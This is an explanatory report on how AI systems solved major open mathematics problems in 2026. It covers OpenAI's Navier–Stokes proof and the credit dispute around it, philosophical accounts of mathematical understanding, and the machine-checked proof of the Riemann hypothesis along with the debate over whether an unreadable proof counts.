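On 16 September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people solved by actively directing AI and would probably not have solved without it. It suggests that anyone who needs a simple split between human and AI solutions should count these as AI, whereas the earlier policy counted them as human. A graph of AI solutions over time could therefore rise that month only because the labels changed.

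### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. In A and B, the task is to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D, that it can break down under an external force. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians have sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave oddly, but the prize problem requires a smooth force.

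On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of versions C and D, with a Lean formalisation. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks.

OpenAI disclosed more about this effort than is usual. On 1 September, it set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, assigning versions A and B to some groups and versions C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that a singularity can form without any external force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

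OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of around 10,000 agents produced the solution about 88 hours after the start.

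The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) while working on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

Whether this counts as an autonomous solution depends on the definition. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so it could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. If so, the core ideas did not come from the people running the agents. But the staff repeatedly redirected the agents as results came in, so the work did not meet Epoch AI's original test for an AI solution, which required that it be free of human direction.

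The proof also draws a good deal on the work of earlier mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that it follows a strategy closely related to one proposed by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a scale of contamination, and this case falls towards the milder end, where the AI builds on published ideas but still has to find the solution.

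### The dispute over credit

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for about a year. Alpöge worked at Anthropic, but Buckmaster described the project as a private collaboration. They built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas and used several AI models, including Claude and Codex. By 15 August they had obtained a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth external force, and a week later had verified the proof in Lean, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

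OpenAI acknowledges that it started because of rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that it later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It credits them as the first to solve the Euler problem with an external force, but says that none of its researchers or agents saw their work before they released it. It also notes that its own Euler result differs in involving no external force.

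The most serious question is whether the pair's unpublished work influenced OpenAI's model, since they had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster said publicly that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He added that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

In its announcement, OpenAI stated that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that its models had improved partly through de-identified data from the pair's use of its products, but it considered this unlikely. The next day, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem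 With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough in August, but not most of their year of work.

The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck first told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster wrote that this turned out not to be true. In its published account, OpenAI says that staff chose the targets and steered the agents, which partly supports Buckmaster, but it doesn't say that they supplied mathematical ideas.

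Their accounts of the private discussions about authorship also conflict. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck replied that he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He said they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

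Buckmaster also took a remark about his career as a threat. Bubeck apologised for it and said he had withdrawn it immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended Bubeck's conduct and said OpenAI had offered to let the pair announce first and to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster declined the proposals. TNW could not independently verify either account of the conversations.

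The Lean proof cannot help resolve any of this, because it contains no record of where its ideas came from. The agents' logs might help, as might records of OpenAI's training data. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the subject.

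## Does solving an open problem show understanding?

What people learn from a solution doesn't guarantee that the AI understands it, or vice versa. Mathematicians might learn a great deal from an object found by a crude search, and an AI that produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis might understand it well before anyone had read it. Whether the AI understands also depends on what counts as understanding, which philosophers and mathematicians disagree about.

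### What understanding might mean

The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses a simple theorem to show the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding it. The number 5 is a sum of two squares (2² + 1²), and so is 13 (3² + 2²). Their product, 65, is one too (8² + 1²). This always happens, and one proof just multiplies out the brackets:

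(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone can check this identity, but it seems to come from nowhere. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is the norm of such a number, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. Avigad observes that even experts feel they have grasped something valuable when they see this proof.

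In his 2008 chapter "Understanding proofs", Avigad develops his own account, in which understanding consists of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and could also find that proof and others like it. Someone who understands the concept of a group, the algebraic structure that describes symmetries, can define it, recognise examples and apply theorems about it. Avigad sets aside how the abilities arise, so the same standard applies to a student, a neural network or a community of mathematicians. On this account, solving a problem is direct evidence of understanding, but it shows only one of the many abilities that make up an understanding of the subject.

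Other philosophers ask whether someone grasps why a theorem holds. Mark Steiner opened this debate in 1978 by distinguishing proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. Roughly, Steiner thought an explanatory proof shows how the result depends on a characteristic property of the objects involved, so that changing the property changes the result in a predictable way. The proof with norms does this. If we replace i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same reasoning shows that multiplying two numbers of this form gives another number of the same form. For example, 3 is 1² + 2×1² and 11 is 3² + 2×1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2×4².

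Philip Kitcher and Michael Friedman instead linked explanation to unification, in which a few patterns of argument account for many different results. Tappenden's *Proof Style and Understanding in Mathematics I* examines how well this view fits mathematics. Marc Lange argues that a proof explains a striking feature of a theorem, such as a symmetry, by tracing it to a similar feature of the assumptions. All these philosophers would want more from an AI than a correct proof, because multiplying out the brackets is also a correct proof. They would want to know whether the AI can identify what the result depends on, connect it with other results, or work out what happens when an assumption changes.

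In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians advance human understanding, and that theorems are a means to this. He measured success by whether people can think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote the essay without its context. Thurston was partly defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used some of his work as an example. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding comes on many levels, and that Thurston was describing the level a teacher might want students to reach.

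Thurston's standard measures what people gain, so an AI's solution could meet it even if the AI understood nothing. The closest equivalent for an AI would be to become better able to think about other problems after working on one. A single solution cannot show this improvement, but an AI could show it by, for instance, introducing a concept and then using it to solve problems it had previously failed on.

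### The argument from solving to understanding

People who take a solved problem as a sign of understanding usually rely, at least implicitly, on three premises:

1. The solution was not available to copy.
2. The system did not find it by blind search.
3. Finding it in any other way requires grasping why it works.

Choosing an open problem makes the first premise much more likely to hold, although contamination remains a risk. Repeated solutions can provide further evidence, since a model recalling a hidden solution would probably give the same argument each time. Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among GPT-6 Astra's four proofs of Erdős problem 126, and three among its six disproofs of problem 74. Its two disproofs of problem 1 seemed essentially the same, which might just mean that there is one natural way to reach the answer. They describe their comparison as a first,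 superficial examination, and caution that mathematicians can disagree about when two proofs are really different.

A model can still solve an open problem using mostly borrowed ideas. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used ideas from algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry in which Erdős posed the problem. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in that area would probably have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, though it counts recognising an unexpected connection as a form of creativity. Mathematicians also build their proofs largely from other people's techniques, so borrowing does not rule out understanding. But some of the insight in a solution may belong to the people who developed those techniques.

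### Search with a perfect checker

Blind search, which means trying candidates without any idea of which are more promising, would solve almost no interesting problem. If a proof takes 50 steps, with ten options at each step, and only one sequence works, a random guess would succeed on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

More realistically, a system might make good guesses, most of which fail, and a perfect checker would pick out the one that works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of solving the problem within 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At $300 per attempt, this would cost at most $90,000. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance, 300 attempts would be enough about 26% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000.

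If a reliable checker removed the wrong answers, an announcement of the solution would look the same whether the system succeeds on 1% of attempts or on all of them. Without a checker, a system with a 1% success rate might produce 300 answers, about three of them right, and somebody would have to find those three. If a checker accepted just 1% of the wrong answers, about half of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Mathematicians had no automatic checker in the first round of First Proof. Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

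A 1% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the system can tell a good proof from a bad one, but strong evidence that it is not guessing blindly. In the example with 50 steps, a system that succeeds once in 100 attempts has narrowed 10⁵⁰ possibilities to the equivalent of 100, leaving the checker to find the correct one. Mathematicians also try many ideas that fail and publish the one that succeeds.

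GPT-6 Astra had both high and low success rates in repeated attempts on FrontierMath Erdős. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt would do that only once in a trillion sets of six.

But across problems 548 and 571 and the 56 conjectures that it tried repeatedly and never solved, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in two of 178 attempts, or about 1%. Two to five attempts per conjecture are too few to tell whether it has a small chance on many of these conjectures or a good chance on two and none on the rest. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 172 attempts at the 56 unsolved conjectures would still fail about 18% of the time, so it might solve some of them within a few hundred attempts.

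Even six successes out of six do not show that the model rarely makes mistakes, because it could correct them during each attempt. Each attempt at problem 74 lasted between 5 and 19 hours, and in that time the model could test its drafts in Lean, read the errors and try again. A fairer test of the model's own judgement would be to ask how confident it is in a proof before it can run the check.

It is harder to say what guides the guesses. Avigad notes that older theorem-proving programs, which searched by fixed logical rules, tended to get lost because the number of possible steps grows so quickly. Neural networks are better at suggesting promising directions, even when they get the details wrong. The Schneier on Security essay similarly attributes the Jacobian counterexample to a combination of learned intuition and extensive computer search. Avigad considers the ability to find a way through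 a huge number of options a large part of understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding means grasping why a theorem holds could reply that a sense of which steps look promising may come from patterns in earlier proofs, without any grasp of why those proofs work.

The instructions a model receives also affect the search. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* (2026) describes a mathematician who asked a model to solve an open problem and got a careful survey of the literature. The mathematician then told the model to act like a researcher by proposing lemmas (intermediate results used in a proof), trying to build a counterexample and finding where the standard methods fail. The output changed completely. This suggests that the model had abilities the first request did not bring out, but also that it did not choose a research strategy until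 someone described one.

### Does finding a solution require grasping why it works?

The third premise is the weakest, because even people can solve some problems without being able to explain the solution. We could find the identity for sums of two squares by expanding both sides and matching terms. An AI could likewise find a formula by comparing candidates with a numerical value, or a counterexample by adjusting a formula until it passes the test. The answer would be correct, but the solver might have no idea why it exists.

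Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people who study a proof want to know not only whether each step is correct but also why the steps come in that order. Hamami and Morris (2024) similarly argue in *Understanding in mathematics* that someone understands a proof when they can rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. A solver that reached a valid proof through a long series of local choices might have had no such plan.

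General proofs are better evidence of understanding than isolated objects, because it is harder to see how a solver could reach them without a plan. GPT-6 Astra's proof of Erdős problem 548 is a good example. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, but not the whole conjecture.

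For every ordering of the n points, the proof counts the links that start at the first point. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and each link has two ends, so a network with m links gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!. The crucial step shows that this total is at most C + (k − 2)n!, where C counts certain ways of placing the tree inside the network. If the network does not contain the tree, C is zero, and rearranging gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any network with more links than that must therefore contain the tree.

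Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. The conjecture does not mention orderings, and the inequality that makes the proof work is stronger and less obvious than the conjecture itself. Choosing it suggests that the model had some idea of what it would achieve. But the model may instead have tried many inequalities and dropped the ones that failed. The successful attempt took 20 hours and two others failed, so the model had plenty of time for trial and error. The final proof does not show which happened, although a record of the model's working might help.

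The lack of explanation in a formal proof is not evidence against understanding either, because Adamczewski and Bloom's test asked only for a proof that Lean would accept. For problem 1, GPT-6 Astra constructed a sequence of matrices (grids of numbers) with special properties. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices (regular arrangements of points in space) and found this more natural. Bloom gained understanding this way, but that doesn't show whether the model could have given the same interpretation if asked.

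### Can we judge an AI as we judge people?

One strong reply to such doubts is that we also infer other people's understanding from what they do, because we cannot look inside their heads. Avigad notes that if we ask a teacher what it means for a student to understand complex analysis, the teacher will probably list the problems the student can solve and the theorems they can apply. Van Kerkhove and a co-author (2021) go further and argue that claims about understanding always amount to claims about abilities. On this view, it would be unfair to demand more than abilities from a machine.

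John Searle's "Chinese room" is the best-known objection. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are convincing, yet Searle concluded that neither the person nor the rulebook understands the language. For someone who accepts this conclusion, no solved problem could prove that an AI understands mathematics. But the objection would apply to any test the AI passed, so we can't use it to distinguish a system with a broad command of a subject from one with a narrow trick.

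Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, warn about the habit of abandoning a test of intelligence once computers pass it. People treated good chess as a sign of intelligence, but largely stopped once computers could beat chess masters by exploring huge numbers of moves. Klowden and Tao suggest that, for now, being able to explain and defend a proof coherently is still a marker of real understanding. They also ask whether we would have to change the test again if AI passed that one too.

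When a person solves a research problem, we can safely assume that they can also do many easier things, because people normally learn those first. We cannot assume this of an AI system, whatever goes on inside it, because AI systems do not acquire abilities in the same order. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao described models that could solve a complex problem more accurately than human experts and also make elementary mistakes, such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. Models have improved a good deal since then, but we still have to test the easier abilities directly.

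### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that getting one version right isn't enough.

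The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for any success in four tries, those models solved every family of question variants. But when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most generous and the strictest score ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

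Part of this drop is expected, because a model that was right 97% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time if its errors were independent. The result still shows that the leading models had the abilities these questions call for and sometimes failed to use them. If understanding consists of abilities, it can be real but unreliable, as it often is in people.

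The test has limited bearing on mathematics. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a neon sign is little evidence of how well a model understands prime numbers. The questions are also unrepresentative of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that people would find shocking. Their results are better evidence about the breadth of a model's competence. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures with AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which shows why we cannot infer everyday competence from a famous theorem, or dismiss the theorem because of a mistake about coffee mugs.

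A closer test of mathematical understanding would apply the same method to a solved problem. Examiners could change an assumption, ask what follows, and repeat each question several times. A model that understood why its proof worked should usually answer correctly, and should give the same answer each time.

### Finding the right question

All the benchmarks of open problems give the AI a question that a person has chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt as saying that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. He describes his research as a search for "the most basic situation in which our understanding fails", and treats problem-solving as secondary. Anthropic (2026) reports a similar point from the organisers of First Proof, who say that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, and concludes that tests of AI will have to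 move from solving problems to generating questions.

The two skills overlap more than this suggests. A hard proof often depends on intermediate statements that nobody has supplied, such as the inequality in GPT-6 Astra's proof about trees. An AI that finds one has done some of what Litt describes. Some systems also use invented problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from problems that another model generated, Avigad notes, and systems often do better on a hard problem if they first invent easier versions and solve those. But these problems are invented to help with the problem in hand, and deciding what is worth asking when nobody has set a target takes a different kind of judgement.

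The four proofs of problem 126 illustrate the difference. GPT-6 Astra's distinct arguments gave bounds of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). All three bounds grow faster than log n, as the question required, so Adamczewski and Bloom's test gave the proofs equal credit. A mathematician who had proved the weakest bound would naturally ask how much it could be improved. The test stopped each attempt once Lean accepted a proof, so we cannot tell whether the model would have pursued that question.

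The ability to find new questions is hard to score, because no program can decide whether a question is interesting. A model can generate any number of unsolved statements by changing the details of existing ones. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* uses an expert to judge whether a proposed rule is natural, which is a milder version of the same problem. A test of new questions would need similar judgements, probably over a longer period.

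Explanation is easier to test, but a fluent explanation can mislead. Models are trained on many explanations of proofs and can write one in the same style, whether or not it reflects how they found the result. Teachers have a similar problem with students who have memorised a proof, so they ask them to justify a particular step, answer an objection or apply the method elsewhere. Such answers are easier to mark than a general summary, and Lean could check some of them.

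Transfer to new problems may be the most informative test, because it bears on all three accounts of understanding. It requires several abilities, depends on knowing what made the first solution work, and would show whether the AI thinks more effectively after solving a problem than before. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids related problems, since Bloom chose the conjectures so that solving one would not immediately solve another. But seven of its problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight might be enough to solve all seven, though this would surprise them. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven. If a later model solved one, examiners could give it the other six with and without its own proof, and see whether the proof helped.

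## What does a proof that nobody understands establish?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, but nobody fully understood it at the time, including the mathematician who released it. Computers had checked every step, so mathematicians were certain the hypothesis was true before anyone could properly explain why. They disagree about how valuable that certainty is without an explanation.

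### The hypothesis

A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. Up to one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. At one million, the hypothesis implies an error below 550.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. The sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the values of s at which the function equals 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on matter little. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that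 the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single line.

The line matters because each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and the wave's height grows roughly like the number raised to the power of the zero's real part. For one million, that power is 1,000 (the square root) if the real part is 1/2, and about 31,600 if it is 3/4.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

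### The proof of November 2026

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Anthropic reported that Claude's August result about the zeros of the zeta function had come out of a failed attempt at the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged then that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before the proof appeared, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in about 2035.

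Alpöge dates the final stage of the work from 6 October to 16 November. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method uses a function that vanishes several times over at the same points, and anything similar is hard to find for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards a simplified case where a substitute existed. Claude suggested extending the idea to the full problem by linking together a very long chain of known operations. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

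Alpöge therefore knew the plan of the proof but had not mastered much of its mathematics, and few people could have. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note, with no paper. Alpöge had also generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but considered it unreadable and did not release it. Some news coverage has given that page count as the length of the Lean code.

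By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the files. The proof used the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case Lean itself had a bug. Their certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a successful check of the generalized version too.

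### A readable proof that did not hold up

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof in *Hurried Announcement*. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been examining it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text before anyone announced it.

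About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Conrad described the draft as "undergoing major revision", according to the blog Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed.

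The project also found that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This problem is more serious than a false statement, which an author can often repair, because proving the step would mean proving the hypothesis. The draft therefore still lacks the essential part of a proof.

Of the two proofs, only the one that people could not read had established the theorem by the end of November. A few days of work with Lean had also been a more reliable guide to correctness than an expert's months of reading.

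### Does a proof have to be readable?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians should want more from a proof than correctness. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then follow the proof and, at least in principle, check it for themselves. Ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can check them because they understand the proofs. Checking a formal proof doesn't require that understanding, so the proof may not pass any ideas on to anyone.

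Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, was similarly dissatisfied with the Riemann proof. McBurnett quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard takes for granted that the theorem is true and is complaining about the missing explanation.

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest such map, so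 no map needs five colours. The calculation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could look over all of it. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem was not surveyable, so belief in the theorem rested partly on the reliability of a machine, much as belief in an experimental result does. Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed the meaning of "proof", though he did not reject the theorem himself. He compared trust in a computer with the trust of imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them.

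The comparison fits the Riemann proof less well than it might seem. Nobody has to take Claude's word for the proof, because anyone with enough computing power can check it with programs that Claude did not write. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability is only a way of finding out whether a proof is correct. If that is right, a more reliable way can replace it. Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that removed most of the remaining doubt about the computer's part.

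If a person had to be able to follow every step of a proof, the four-colour theorem would still not have one, which is a good reason to reject that requirement. De Toffoli and Duede could instead require only that people can share the main ideas, and Appel and Haken's proof meets that standard. Its strategy fits into a paragraph, and readers can see why checking the arrangements is enough even if they cannot do the checking themselves. Hardly anyone could have explained the strategy of the Riemann proof in this way when it appeared.

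For the Riemann hypothesis, the lack of an explanation was a bigger obstacle than the length of the Lean code. Claude also wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines, according to Anthropic. That code is hardly easier to read, but mathematicians have had Andrew Wiles's written proof since the 1990s.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that something valuable was missing, but that doesn't mean the hypothesis was still unproved. The Lean files have not changed since 20 November. If they became a proof only when people could explain them, the hypothesis would be gradually turning into a theorem as the explanations improved. It is simpler to accept that the files proved the hypothesis at once and that mathematicians are still learning why it holds. Thurston made much the same distinction in his 1994 essay, where he attributed the controversy over the four-colour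 theorem mostly to a desire to understand the proof rather than to doubts about the theorem.

### What the answer is worth by itself

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". The proof of the hypothesis established the conclusions of all these results at once.

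One example is a test for primes that Gary Miller published in 1976. To test a number n, a computer does a quick calculation with each whole number up to some limit, and a single failure shows that n is not prime. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, any n that passes every calculation up to a limit of 2(ln n)² must be prime. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 calculations. With a Lean proof of the hypothesis, this guarantee would no longer depend on an unproved assumption. People could rely on it without reading the Lean code, although the practical gain would be small because other methods can already certify primes without such an assumption.

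A theorem that depends on a stronger hypothesis does not benefit in the same way. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats after six digits, and for any prime p, the expansion of 1/p repeats after at most p − 1 digits. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that infinitely many primes reach this maximum, but only by assuming the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns more general number systems. The November proof does not cover the extended hypothesis, so somebody has to adapt its method.

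This work has already begun. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of these number systems, although its result still assumes three published theorems. The extension supports the expectation that the proof will be a source of new ideas. It also suggests that people working with AI can reuse a method before anyone understands it thoroughly.

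### From the first proof to the right proof

Finding a proof is only the start of a longer process that Tao describes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. It has five stages:

1. Generation: someone finds a proof.
2. Verification: people or computers check that it is correct.
3. Exposition: someone explains the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it.
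4. Acceptance: referees examine the work, a journal publishes it, and other mathematicians come to rely on it.
5. Canonicalization: the result gets its natural form and enters textbooks.

Tao calls the work from exposition onwards "digestion". In passages that McBurnett quotes, Tao describes canonicalization as the point at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", and considers it the most valuable part of the process.

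The right proof can look very different from the first. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini gave a 500-page argument that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored his argument, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Students now usually learn it through Évariste Galois's theory of the symmetries among an equation's solutions, which also explains which equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots.

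When people find proofs, generation, verification and exposition overlap. Someone who has worked on a proof for years usually understands it well enough to write a paper, and referees check the proof by reading the explanation. The Riemann proof was generated and verified before exposition had properly started. On the day it was released, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results from most to least digested in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A human-readable paper on the Euler equations came first and the Riemann proof last.

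By 22 November Rubinstein already had a 265-page draft guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, plus two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements but does not prove any of them outright. Readers can therefore see how the top level of the argument fits together, but they have to trust Lean for much of the rest.

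On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a much shorter formal proof. One edition has about 76,000 lines and another, which they wrote to be readable, has about 300,000. At one line per second, the readable edition would take three and a half days to read, compared with more than six months for the earlier proof. A shorter proof is easier to study, but readers may still not learn from it why the theorem holds.

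Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has since produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that lists the steps accepted without verification. AI may therefore speed up the work of understanding proofs as well as finding them. But McBurnett notes that Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones.

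Acceptance is less settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but drew up its rules before anyone expected AI to find one. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that in early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award the prize.

### Hundreds of unread proofs

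Mathematicians across the field paid attention to the Riemann proof. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 377 results, by Quanta Magazine's count, most of which came from a single prompt. Torres reports that more than a month later, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run some of the standard checks on many of them. McBurnett checked that all the formal proofs in the release were internally consistent, but did not claim to understand any of them.

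A written proof may not match the formal proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may produce a different argument, in which case a successful check does not verify the written one. According to Torres, they show that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof from September. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but readers of the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

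Even so, a result from the October release seems to have helped with the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result, a determinant related to Stepanov's method. Alpöge had recognised a version of that method in OpenAI's work, but without the repeated vanishing that makes it powerful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later.

This is good evidence that an AI-generated proof can contain ideas worth extracting. But it took a specialist who had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student to see what this one could lead to. With hundreds of results arriving on the same day and few specialists in each area, many of the results may go a long time without such a reader.

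### When solving problems becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A school judged by exam results, for example, may teach students to pass exams and neglect the subject.

Tao applies this to mathematics. Solving problems was never the only goal, but it used to be a good sign of progress towards the others, such as understanding a subject better and developing methods that work elsewhere. People usually had to make that progress to solve a hard problem. AI systems that aim directly at solutions may solve many more problems without bringing the same benefits.

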